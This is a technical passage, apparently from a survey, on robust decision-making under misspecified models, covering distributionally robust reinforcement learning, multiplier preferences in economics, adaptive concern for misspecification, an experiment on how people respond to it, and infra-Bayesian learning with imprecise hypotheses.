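With $\delta$ at about 0.02, the best $\eta$ is about 9.9 and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Nature has again moved 0.1 of probability, but the average falls only to 8.0. Nature cannot send the agent to the state with value 0, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, so the average never falls below 6, however large the KL ball is.

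The interval in the two-arm example is also very nearly a KL ball of radius 0.045 around $p=0.55$. Since both outcomes are possible under that nominal model, a total variation ball of radius 0.15 describes the same interval. The two kinds of ball differ most when the nominal model gives some outcome zero probability.

### Learning from a simulator

So far the agent has known the nominal model. Suppose instead that it has a simulator of the nominal environment that returns a random next state for any state and action. The agent never gets samples from the worst-case model. It uses the nominal samples to estimate the nominal probabilities, builds the ball around its estimate and solves the robust problem for that ball. Theorists measure the difficulty by sample complexity, the number of samples needed to guarantee, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$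 of the best possible.

Results for total-variation balls appear in a survey of earlier bounds by Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*. The bounds cover games with any number of players. For a single agent with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the upper and lower bounds agree, up to logarithmic factors, at

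$$\frac{S A H^3\min(1/\delta,\,H)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Surprisingly, robustness reduces the data needed for learning. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the problem becomes an ordinary, non-robust one and the bound grows to order $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$. For 100-step episodes and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is ten times smaller than this. This is because nature can divert the agent from any state to the worst one with probability $\delta$ at every step. The advantage of being in a good state therefore lasts only about $1/\delta$ steps, and the agent need not estimate longer-lasting effects.

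KL balls have the opposite effect, because nature can greatly increase the probability of rare events. With a radius of 0.02, it can raise a nominal probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 12 in 1,000, but it cannot raise a probability of zero. The learner therefore has to find out whether a rare disaster is possible, which takes thousands of samples if the disaster's probability is 1 in 1,000. Sample bounds for KL balls typically include a factor of $1/P_{\min}$, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

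These bounds are for short episodes. In tasks without a natural end, the agent may care about its long-run average reward, which discounting only approximates. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, September 2026) proved sample bounds for this case. Earlier bounds assumed that every policy eventually mixes thoroughly through the states, or a similar condition. For KL balls, the new bounds need only a weaker condition on the nominal model, that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The ball must also be small enough that nature cannot remove any nominal transition entirely. For sa-rectangular sets, if the rarest transition has probability 0.01, the radius must be below about 0.01. For total variation balls, the bounds hold for any positive radius, even without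 the condition on the nominal model.

Their algorithm draws $n$ samples for each state and action, solves a discounted robust problem with $\gamma=1-1/\sqrt n$ and rescales the answer. With 10,000 samples each, it uses $\gamma=0.99$. The number of samples it needs to learn a good policy is of order

$$\frac{SA\cdot\mathrm{Span}^2}{P_{\min}^{2}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where the span is the total extra reward that the best starting state gives over the worst, relative to the long-run average. In tests on a three-state problem, the error in the estimated average fell almost exactly as $1/\sqrt n$ for every type of set.

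However, the span can be very large. It is at most $1/\delta$ for total variation, again because nature can keep diverting the agent, but for KL balls it can grow exponentially with the number of states. Lu and colleagues prove that with ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the span can exceed a billion, which is roughly how many attempts it takes to get nine successes in a row when each has a 1 in 10 chance. The theorem still holds in such a case, but using it would take more data than anyone could collect.

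### Learning from the training environment alone

A simulator lets the learner start from any state it likes. An agent that learns online has to reach each state by acting, and it can act only in the nominal environment, although theorists judge it by its worst case over the whole set. Its robust regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big]$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state, $V^{*}$ is the best achievable worst-case value and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the worst-case value of the policy the agent used in episode $k$.

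In algorithms for this problem, the agent is optimistic about parts of the training environment it has not yet explored and pessimistic about how the real environment might differ from the training environment. In each episode, it estimates the nominal transition probabilities from all the data it has collected and computes worst-case values over the ball around that estimate. It then adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and follows the policy that has the highest estimated value.

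Exploration cannot help if the worst case includes states that never occur in training. Suppose a delivery robot always stays on the road in training and earns 10 per episode. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, nature can put it in a ditch with probability 0.1. One of two levers in the ditch rescues the robot for a reward of 8, and the other does nothing. However long the robot trains, it never learns which lever is right. If it picks one at random, its worst-case value is 9.4 per episode, compared with 9.8 if it knew the right lever.

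Researchers call this problem support shift, a term that Farhat and colleagues credit to *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024). Farhat and colleagues proved a lower bound for games with several learning agents. With total-variation sets, there is a game in which every algorithm has regret of at least order

$$\delta K\min(H,\,A)$$

where $A$ is now the number of combinations of the players' actions. Since this is proportional to $K$, the average loss per episode never shrinks. In states that training does not cover, as *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) puts it, a learner may do no better than guess at random.

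One way to avoid this problem is the fail-state assumption, which says that the worst states give no reward and that the agent can never leave them. Nature's worst choice is then to send the agent to one of these states, and the agent has nothing to learn about them because no action there makes any difference. Farhat and colleagues prove that regret under this assumption grows only as $\sqrt K$. The assumption is plausible for a robot that might break beyond repair, but not for the robot in the ditch, which could have saved itself if it had known how.

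KL balls and chi-squared balls both avoid support shift without the fail-state assumption. The chi-squared divergence averages squared relative changes in probability. For chi-squared balls of radius $\delta$, Ghosh and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs about $SAH^5(1+\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples and that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. For KL balls, their lower bound is of order $SAH^5/(P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2)$, but their upper bound has an additional factor of $e^{2H^2}$. This factor is about $10^{87}$ for ten-step episodes, so the upper bound is little help in estimating how many samples the algorithm needs in practice.

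A KL or chi-squared ball assumes that nothing can happen in deployment that could not happen in training. This is a strong assumption, although Ghosh and colleagues present the lack of structural assumptions as an advantage of their approach. In the example above, a KL ball around the training environment rules out the ditch, and the agent's guarantee is easy to achieve because it does not cover the ditch. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the training environment was built, and no amount of data from that environment can show whether it is.

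A milder form of the same problem occurs when the agent rarely visits some states in training. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures the difficulty by comparing how often the agent visits each state in the worst case and in training. If a state is a thousand times more common in the worst case than in training, the agent needs far more episodes to learn what to do there. This measure is useful for theory, but a designer who does not know the nominal model cannot compute it in advance.

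Robust learning is also harder with several agents. Farhat and colleagues construct a game without support shift in which regret is still at least of order $\sqrt{KA}$, where $A$ is the number of combinations of the agents' actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations. In ordinary games, learners can avoid this dependence on $A$ by estimating their own rewards directly from samples. Robust learners need the transition probabilities to work out the worst case, so they have to explore many more combinations.

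Most of these results are for problems small enough to list every state. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) proves a regret bound that depends on the complexity of the class of value functions, such as a class of neural networks, rather than on the number of states or actions. The proof still assumes that the worst case stays within what is possible in training. Robust values can also be harder to approximate than nominal ones, so a network that represents the nominal values well may represent the robust values badly.

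### Tests with deep reinforcement learning

These theorems do not show whether robust training helps large neural networks in practice. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, compared robust methods with standard reinforcement learning under 273 configurations of changes to the environment, and the robust methods did better as a group. This does not show that every robust method helps, or how much robust training reduces reward when the environment does not change.

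*AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests language models trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools. The benchmark disturbs the outcomes of the models' actions. For example, a tool may time out, hit a rate limit, or return an access error. The benchmark's own three-billion-parameter models learned through domain randomisation, which varies the training environment at random. This prepares a model for the average disturbance rather than the worst one. The table gives accuracy for one of these models and three others, with margins of error of about 0.03 to 0.07.

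| Model | No disturbance | Timeouts | Rate limits | Access errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL-DR-Full, 3 billion parameters, domain randomisation | 0.643 | 0.548 | 0.191 | 0.216 |
| ToolRL-Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.704 | 0.337 | 0.256 | 0.302 |
| LoopTool, 8 billion | 0.714 | 0.698 | 0.276 | 0.065 |
| MUA-RL, 14 billion | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.352 | 0.181 |

The model with domain randomisation lost about two thirds of its accuracy under rate limits and access errors. It handled timeouts much better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model and access errors much better than LoopTool, but scored lowest of the four models under rate limits. The models differ in size and training, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of domain randomisation. However, a model can do well under one disturbance and very badly under another. LoopTool, for example, lost almost nothing under timeouts but about nine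 tenths of its accuracy under access errors.

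## The robust-control view: treat every model as an approximation

Robust control suits an agent whose nominal model is useful but probably false. In a robust Markov decision process, nature can choose any model in the uncertainty set without penalty, but none outside it. In the version of robust control that economists adopted, nature can choose almost any model, but incurs a penalty that grows with the model's distance from the nominal one.

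### From engineering to economics

Until about 1975, control theorists worked out the best policy for a system by assuming that their model of it was correct. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) recounts that these policies sometimes performed much worse than they should have. Control theorists responded by developing ways to design policies that work well for every model close to an approximating model. At about the same time, macroeconomists were importing the older theory to build models in which everyone knows how the economy works.

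Hansen and Sargent objected that economists doubted their own models but assumed that the people in those models did not. For example, economists removed seasonal patterns from their data because their models explained those patterns badly, yet they assumed that the households and central banks in the models trusted the models completely. Hansen and Sargent instead modeled households and central banks that share the economists' doubts.

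In their setup, the next state of the economy is a linear function of the present state and the agent's action, plus a random shock with mean zero. An imaginary opponent can shift the mean of the shock. The shift can depend on past states, so the opponent can imitate dynamics that the agent's model leaves out. A shift of size $v$ in a standard normal shock creates a KL divergence of $v^2/2$, and the opponent incurs a penalty proportional to that divergence. The agent picks the policy that does best against this opponent. If the penalty is infinite, the opponent never shifts the mean, and the problem reduces to ordinary control.

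They illustrated the method with a small model of monetary policy, in which a central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation and output steady. They compared an interest-rate rule designed for a correct model with two robust rules that allowed for increasing amounts of error. The robust rules did worse than the first if the model was right, but better against the kinds of error they were designed for.

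### The multiplier formula

The same idea applies to any choice with uncertain rewards. Let $q$ be the nominal distribution over outcomes, $u$ the reward, and $\lambda>0$ the agent's concern that $q$ is wrong. The agent values an option at

$$V_\lambda=\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}$$

Economists call these multiplier preferences. To find the minimum, define a tilted distribution that shifts probability from high rewards to low ones:

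$$p^*(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{-\lambda u(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\lambda u}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log q(y)=\log p^*(y)+\lambda u(y)+\log Z$. Putting this into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[u]-\log Z$$

If we divide by $\lambda$ and add $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$, the expected rewards cancel. What remains is $\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)-\frac1\lambda\log Z$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and its smallest value is zero, at $p=p^*$. Therefore

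$$V_\lambda=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\lambda u}\big]$$

This is the same tilt that nature uses in a KL ball, but here $\lambda$ sets its size directly.

Because $V_\lambda$ is a minimum, the expected reward under the true distribution $p$ is at least $V_\lambda-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this lower bound when the model is right, but makes it fall more slowly as the model gets worse.

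The formula also shows that this agent ranks options by the expectation of $-e^{-\lambda u}$ under $q$. It therefore behaves like an ordinary expected-utility agent that trusts its model but is more averse to risk. If it has one nominal model and doubts all of it equally, it obeys the sure-thing principle and does not reverse its plans. For the same reason, it cannot have the usual strict preferences in Ellsberg's urn problem unless it doubts some probabilities more than others or starts from several models.

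### One trusted arm, or two doubted ones

Suppose the agent's nominal model of the uncertain arm is $p=0.55$. The table compares that arm with the safe arm, first when the agent fully trusts the safe arm's success rate of 0.5 and then when it doubts both arms equally.

| Concern $\lambda$ | Worst-case $p$ | Uncertain arm | Safe arm, trusted | Safe arm, doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
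| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 0.4 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.427 | 0.500 | 0.380 |

At $\lambda=0.2$, nature lowers $p$ to 0.500 and incurs a penalty of 0.025, so the uncertain arm is worth 0.525. At $\lambda=1$, the penalty for the same change in $p$ is smaller, and the arm's value falls to 0.427. If the agent trusts the safe arm, it switches to that arm once $\lambda$ rises just above 0.4.

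If the agent doubts both arms equally, it prefers the uncertain arm at every $\lambda$. Both arms pay either 1 or 0, so the arm with the higher nominal chance of success always has the higher value. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove more generally that, under KL and similar penalties, an agent is at least as willing to bet on one event as on another if every model it takes seriously makes the first event at least as likely as the second.

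Doubt therefore makes the agent favour the safe arm only if it trusts that arm more. If a designer applies the same $\lambda$ to everything, the agent is no more cautious in choices like this one, however large $\lambda$ is. Deciding which parts of the model to trust can matter more than choosing the value of $\lambda$.

The table also shows that an agent starting from a single model loses the information that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.7. At $\lambda=1$ the worst-case $p$ is 0.310, which is below that range. As $\lambda$ grows further, the uncertain arm's value falls towards 0, because the arm can fail under the nominal model.

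### A set of models, all of them doubted

An agent can also have several models worth taking seriously and still suspect that all of them are wrong. A government that sets climate policy with competing climate models is in this position. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the models that have some scientific or practical motivation "structured" and collect them in a set $Q$. All other distributions are "unstructured", and the agent uses them only to test how badly a decision could turn out if the structured models are wrong. It values an option at

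$$V_Q=\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]+\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\Big\}$$

where $c(p,q)$ measures the distance from $q$ to $p$ and is zero only when they are equal. Models in $Q$ carry no penalty, and others carry a penalty that depends on their distance from the nearest member of $Q$. If $c$ is the KL divergence divided by $\lambda$, we can swap the two minimisations, and the value becomes the lowest multiplier value over $Q$:

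$$V_Q=\min_{q\in Q}\Big\{-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-\lambda u}\big]\Big\}$$

The agent can compute this without searching through the unstructured models. If $c$ is instead based on the chi-squared divergence, the value is approximately the mean reward minus $\lambda/2$ times the reward's variance, again for the worst $q$ in $Q$.

For the uncertain arm, the size of $Q$ and the size of $\lambda$ have separate effects:

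| | No concern about misspecification | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ contains only $p=0.55$ | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| $Q$ contains every $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.291 |

The top left entry is ordinary expected reward, and the bottom left entry is the maxmin value. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe a maxmin agent as averse to ambiguity but neutral about misspecification.

Their axioms concern two rankings. The agent's considered ranking may be incomplete, leaving two options unranked when the structured models disagree. The ranking that governs its choices must be complete, because the agent has to choose something. A consistency axiom requires the agent's choices to follow the considered ranking wherever it ranks the options. A caution axiom requires the agent to take a sure payment over an uncertain option unless the considered ranking favours the uncertain one. This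 produces the minimum over $Q$.

Further axioms link the rankings to $Q$. If two options give the same result with probability one under every structured model, the agent must be indifferent between them. The models in $Q$ and their mixtures are also the only ones under which an option's expected utility is never below the agent's valuation of it.

The most important axiom for misspecification concerns the size of the stakes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms imply that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes a maxmin agent's choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop this requirement, and prove that an agent that kept it would have to be a maxmin agent. In the two-arm example, an agent with $\lambda=0.2$ pulls the uncertain arm when a success gives a reward of 1. If a success on either arm gives a reward of 5, the uncertain arm is worth 2.14 and the trusted safe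 arm 2.5, so the agent switches. This makes some sense, because the same error in $p$ now loses five times as much reward. But it also means that a value of $\lambda$ can't be interpreted without knowing the units of reward.

The criterion shares some weaknesses with earlier ones. The minimum over $Q$ makes the agent at least as pessimistic as a maxmin agent, so it never values the uncertain arm above 0.4. The penalty is also infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an event every structured model rules out, so the agent takes no precautions against such events, just as with a KL ball. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that the agent commits to a plan at the start to avoid the problem of plan reversals.

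An agent that finds the caution axiom too strict can instead average the multiplier values over $Q$. This requires a prior over models that the agent believes are all wrong, which seems contradictory. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading each prior weight as the probability that a model is the closest available fit. In the earlier fair-coin example, all four candidate biases are wrong, but the agent can still sensibly assign a probability to the true claim that 0.6 fits best.

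### Letting the data set the level of concern

An agent whose model has predicted well for a thousand rounds has less reason to doubt it than one whose model keeps failing. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes $\lambda$ depend on this record. His agent puts a prior on the structured models, updates it by Bayes' rule, and values each action by its average multiplier value under the posterior. It judges the fit of its models by a log-likelihood ratio,

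$$\mathrm{LLR}_t=\log\frac{\text{highest likelihood of the data under any allowed distribution}}{\text{highest likelihood of the data under a model in }Q}$$

and sets $\lambda_t=\mathrm{LLR}_t/(c\,t)$, where $c$ is a positive constant. If the truth is in $Q$, the average $\mathrm{LLR}_t/t$ tends to zero and so does the agent's concern. If it isn't, the average tends to the KL divergence from the truth to the best-fitting model.

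Lanzani gives an example in which a Bayesian agent with no concern for misspecification loses money forever. Each round, the agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out and get 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only 90% and 40%. Its posterior settles on 40%, which is closer to the truth (a KL divergence of 0.081, compared with 0.311 for 90%). It then bets on tails every round and loses 0.2 each time on average.

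With Lanzani's rule, $\lambda$ tends to $0.081/c$. Under the 40% model, betting on tails has a positive multiplier value only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.405, so the agent ends up staying out if $c$ is less than 0.2. If the agent's models had included a 60% model, its concern about misspecification would have faded and it would have bet on heads, gaining 0.2 a round.

The example illustrates two properties that Lanzani wants from such a rule. A rule is safe if the agent's long-run average reward is at least about what it could guarantee against every possible outcome. It is consistent if the agent does nearly as well as possible whenever one of its models is right or very nearly right. He compares three types of agent, which differ in how they scale the log-likelihood ratio with time:

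| Type | Example of a rule | $\lambda$ in the long run if every model is wrong | Behaviour, if it settles down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $\mathrm{LLR}_t/t^{1.5}$ | tends to 0 | Expected-reward choice under the best-fitting models (a Berk–Nash equilibrium) |
| Statistician | $\mathrm{LLR}_t/(ct)$ | tends to a positive number | Robust choice around the best-fitting models |
| Demanding | $\mathrm{LLR}_t/\sqrt t$ | grows without limit | Maxmin choice over every distribution its models do not rule out |

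The lenient agent is not safe because it keeps betting on tails in the coin example. The demanding agent is safe but not consistent. Suppose its only model gives heads a 59% chance when the true chance is 60%. The divergence is 0.0002, but the demanding agent multiplies it by $\sqrt t$. After about three million tosses, it stops betting on heads, even though the bet gains 0.2 a round on average. The statistician keeps betting on heads because its concern settles at 0.002 if $c=0.1$.

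Lanzani proves that dividing by $t$ can give both properties, to within any chosen margin, if $c$ suits the problem. He also shows that in some problems, every rule that scales faster or slower lacks at least one of them. This is a good argument for tying caution to the average misfit rather than the total. But the agent still has to choose $c$, and no single value works for every problem. Hansen and Sargent instead set the penalty according to how easily one could detect the error from the available data.

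The theorem also assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. This assumption generally fails in bandits, where each arm produces its own data, so the proof does not cover the two-arm example. Lanzani reports that agents that are patient enough can still achieve consistency in bandits.

His agent can also miss drift, because it compares its models only with other fixed distributions. If the uncertain arm's success probability drifts from 0.7 to 0.4 and the agent's class contains every constant in between, some constant matches the overall frequency of success almost perfectly. The log-likelihood ratio then stays close to zero, so the agent becomes more confident in its model even though the model is wrong.

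Lanzani compares his theory with evidence on taxes. Suppose someone can earn 1 at an average tax rate of 25%, or earn 2 at an average rate of 50% with extra effort that costs 0.4. Earning 1 is better because it leaves 0.75, while earning 2 leaves 0.6 after tax and effort. But a person who earns 2 and believes the tax is a flat 50% expects only 0.5 from earning 1, and so keeps working too much. Someone who notices that the flat-tax model fits badly becomes more cautious and works less. In a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, around 40% of people had beliefs that matched the flat-tax error, but 20% fewer acted on it. This fits the theory, though it would also fit people who respond weakly to their beliefs. Doubt doesn't always correct a mistake. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer who already bids too little can respond to doubt by leaving the market.

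### Cycles of confidence and doubt

The statistician's behaviour may never settle down. Suppose the safe arm always pays 0.5, while the agent's only model of the uncertain arm is $p=0.55$ and the truth is 0.65. Pulls of the uncertain arm raise the average log-likelihood ratio, and rounds on the safe arm lower it because the agent predicts them perfectly. With $c=0.02$, $\lambda$ would reach about 1 if the agent always pulled the uncertain arm. But the agent switches to the safe arm whenever $\lambda$ passes 0.4, and returns once enough safe rounds have restored its confidence in its model. In the long run it pulls the uncertain arm about 39% of the time.

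The agent is avoiding an arm because its rewards are higher than expected. The log-likelihood ratio measures surprise, so unexpectedly high rewards raise it as much as equally improbable low ones. Revising the model would be a better response, but the rule only adjusts how cautious the agent is about the models it already has.

Lanzani uses such cycles to explain swings in monetary policy. The central bank in his example does not realise that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy its model fits well, so the bank gains confidence in the model and adopts an aggressive policy. The model then fits badly, and the bank returns to a conservative policy.

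Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, try to remove these cycles by giving the agent a preference for simple worst cases. They add $\mu H(p)$ to the quantity that nature minimises, where $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ is the entropy of distribution $p$. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so a positive $\mu$ makes nature favour more concentrated distributions. For an arm that pays 1 with nominal probability 0.7, and with $\lambda=1$, the worst-case probability falls from 0.462 at $\mu=0$ to 0.437 at $\mu=0.4$.

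They prove that, with one safe and one risky arm, a strong enough preference for simplicity ends the cycles and the agent settles on the safe arm. The proof assumes that whenever the risky arm looks at least as good as the safe arm, the safe arm's worst case has higher entropy than the risky arm's by some fixed margin. This assumption seems natural in their example, because the safe arm's reward is the same for both outcomes and nature can't lower it by concentrating probability on either.

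However, the entropy term also adds to an arm's value. The safe arm in the example gets a large bonus only because its model assigns equal probabilities to two outcomes that don't affect the reward. If the model made one of those outcomes almost certain, the bonus would nearly disappear, and raising $\mu$ would favour the risky arm. Even with the large bonus, the agent never switches to the safe arm, although Fudenberg and Mudekereza state that it does when $\mu$ is large enough. The risky arm's lead over a safe payment of 0.4 is 0.184 at $\mu=0$, 0.182 at $\mu=0.4$ and never less than 0.111.

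Ending a cycle can lower an agent's reward. In the example with a true $p$ of 0.65, an agent that settled on the safe arm would earn 0.06 less per round than it did while cycling.

### Do people treat misspecification differently?

Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Three layers of uncertainty*, tested whether people distinguish misspecification from ambiguity. They asked 125 students to bet on the colour of a card from a deck drawn at random from a pile. The students chose their own colour and won €20 if they were right. The main comparison was between three piles:

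- Compound risk: half the decks were all black and half all red.
- Ambiguity: every deck was all black or all red, in unknown proportions.
- Misspecification: at least half the decks were all black or all red, in unknown proportions, but the rest might have any mixture of colours.

In a second version, the listed decks were 25% and 75% black. For each pile, the students made twelve choices between the bet and a sure amount of money, which showed how much they valued the bet. If they considered the two colours equally likely, every bet had an expected payoff of €10.

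On average, the students gave up 8.4% of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and another 5.3% to avoid misspecification. The evidence for the misspecification premium was weaker, especially in the version with mixed decks, where it was €0.37 and only marginally significant. When Aydogan and colleagues classified individual answers, about 20% were consistent with expected utility. Another 31% distinguished only between kinds of uncertainty, 8% reacted only to two-stage uncertainty, and 41% did both.

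The third pile doesn't test misspecification alone, because a student could treat the unlisted decks as more models and the whole problem as ambiguity over a larger set. The results show that people will pay for a complete list of the possibilities, but not that they use anything like the multiplier formula when the list is incomplete.

Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 actuaries and insurance professionals, who could win €200, and with 740 students online, each of whom saw only one of the three kinds of pile. The professionals gave up about 13% of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together, and the students gave up about 11%. Yet on average, neither group undervalued the compound lotteries. This counts against Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suggestion that aversion to unknown odds is a mistake, at least if the mistake is poor arithmetic with two-stage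 lotteries.

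## The infra-Bayesian view: learn constraints instead of complete models

Robust planning and robust control both start from a nominal model of the whole environment and then allow for errors in it. An agent in a rich environment may have no such model. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the world is far more complex than the agent. The agent therefore cannot hold an exact model of the world, but it can hold true partial statements about it. For example, a household robot can learn fairly exact probabilities for what happens when it moves an object. It can learn only a set of possible probabilities for how the people around it will behave, and their behaviour may depend on the robot's past actions. Appel and Kosoy suggest that such partial descriptions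 may be far simpler to write down and learn than a complete model.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. An environment is consistent with $M$ if, after every possible history and for every action $a$, the actual distribution of observations belongs to $M(a)$. That distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything the agent has done so far. An ordinary probabilistic model is the special case in which each set contains a single distribution.

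In the two-arm example, the agent might consider hypotheses of the form "in every round, the uncertain arm pays with probability at least $c$", for $c=0.40, 0.45$ and so on up to 0.70. If $p$ jumps unpredictably between 0.55 and 0.7, the hypotheses with $c$ up to 0.55 are all true, and those with higher $c$ are more informative. A Bayesian agent that considers only constant values of $p$ has no true model here.

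The guaranteed value of an action under $M$ is its lowest expected reward over $M(a)$, written $f^M(a)$. The best guarantee, $V_M=\max_a f^M(a)$, is the maximin value of $M$. With $c=0.55$ it is 0.55, and with $c=0.45$ it is 0.5, from the safe arm. Appel and Kosoy define the regret over $T$ rounds as

$$\text{Regret}(M,T)=\max_{\theta\ \text{consistent with}\ M}\Big(T\,V_M-\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big)$$

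The agent does not know which hypotheses are true, so it aims for regret that grows more slowly than $T$ under every one. If it succeeds, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest maximin value of any true hypothesis, which is 0.55 in the example. A maxmin agent that knew only the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, and never tried to learn more, would stay on the safe arm and earn 0.5.

With only two arms, this is easy to achieve. The Exp3 algorithm earns almost as much as the best fixed arm, even if an adversary sets the rewards. The arm with the best guarantee earns at least $V_M$ a round on average, so an agent that earns almost as much as the best arm earns at least almost $V_M$. Kosoy and Pathak point out that every robust bandit with finitely many arms reduces to a problem of this kind. Infinitely many arms, or long sequences of decisions, require new methods.

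### Why the best policy in hindsight is too hard a benchmark

Suppose an episode consists of 20 moves, each left or right, followed by a reward of 0 or 1. The agent's only true hypothesis is that either reward can follow any sequence of moves. In fact, only one sequence, unknown to the agent, earns a reward of 1. The best policy in hindsight earns 1 in every episode, but the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find the right sequence among 1,048,576, because each failed attempt rules out only the sequence it tried. Each extra move per episode doubles the average number of attempts needed.

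Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that shows this more generally. In some robust decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The maximin benchmark avoids this problem. Nature could have given a reward of 0 every time, so the maximin value is 0 and the agent that fails to find the sequence has no regret.

The drawback of this approach is that its benchmark, the maximin value, is lenient. In the earlier drift example, where $p$ fell from 0.7 to 0.4, an agent that assumed a constant $p$ lost about 200 units of reward by switching arms too late. But its average reward up to the switch was 0.5, the same as the safe arm's, so it had no regret relative to the maximin value.

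### Learning constraints with infinitely many arms

Kosoy's work on imprecise bandits includes a simple model of traffic lights. Two roads lead out of a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day the agent sets how long the lights stay red and green at the two junctions, and its reward is minus the drivers' total waiting time. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, which the agent does not know. The split between beach and cinema can vary for any reason, including the weather, the films on offer and the lights themselves.

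A hypothesis here consists of two numbers, the average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the crossing road. For any setting of the lights, the worst case is that all the leisure drivers take the road with the longer wait. Ordinary bandit algorithms do not apply because the traffic follows no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit algorithms do not apply either, because there are infinitely many settings and the results of one may be of little use in predicting the results of nearby ones. Drivers might change their habits abruptly when a light passes some threshold.

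Kosoy's algorithm extends the optimism of UCB to hypotheses of this kind:

1. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, it finds the one with the highest maximin value.
2. It plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly and averages the outcomes, until the average can rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses.
3. It discards the hypotheses that do not fit the average and starts again.

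The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the worst outcomes that hypothesis allows. If the arm earns the guaranteed value, the agent has lost nothing. If it keeps earning less, the outcomes contradict the hypothesis and the agent drops it.

Over $N$ rounds, the regret is of order $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of arms, but it grows with the dimension of the hypothesis space. It also grows when a constraint only just touches the edge of the range of possible outcomes, because a small error in the constraint can then greatly change the worst case. If the best arm's worst case beats every other arm's best case by a fixed margin, the regret grows only logarithmically in $N$.

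The proof requires constraints in the form of equations, such as "leisure trips average 0.6". Inequalities can be much harder to learn. Every long run of outcomes tests an equation's definite prediction, but outcomes may satisfy an inequality by such a wide margin that they hardly test it. Kosoy describes a family in which each hypothesis confines the average outcome to one half of a $D$-dimensional ball, and shows that regret must grow at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $N^{0.9}$ for $D=21$. The hypotheses in the two-arm example are also inequalities, but there the agent can just compare the arms.

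### Mistakes that nobody notices

A similar difficulty arises without any rewards or probabilities. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a learner that predicts which labels are possible in each situation. One example is the motion of a car. Physics limits how far a car at rest can move in the next second, but the driver decides whether it moves at all. A hypothesis $h$ gives a set of allowed labels $h(x)$ for each situation $x$, and the learner also predicts a set, $\alpha$. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis and $y$ is the label that occurs, the prediction is correct when

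$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x)$$

A learner finds out immediately when it is overconfident, because the label that occurs is one it left out, but it may never find out that it was underconfident and included a label that the true hypothesis forbids.

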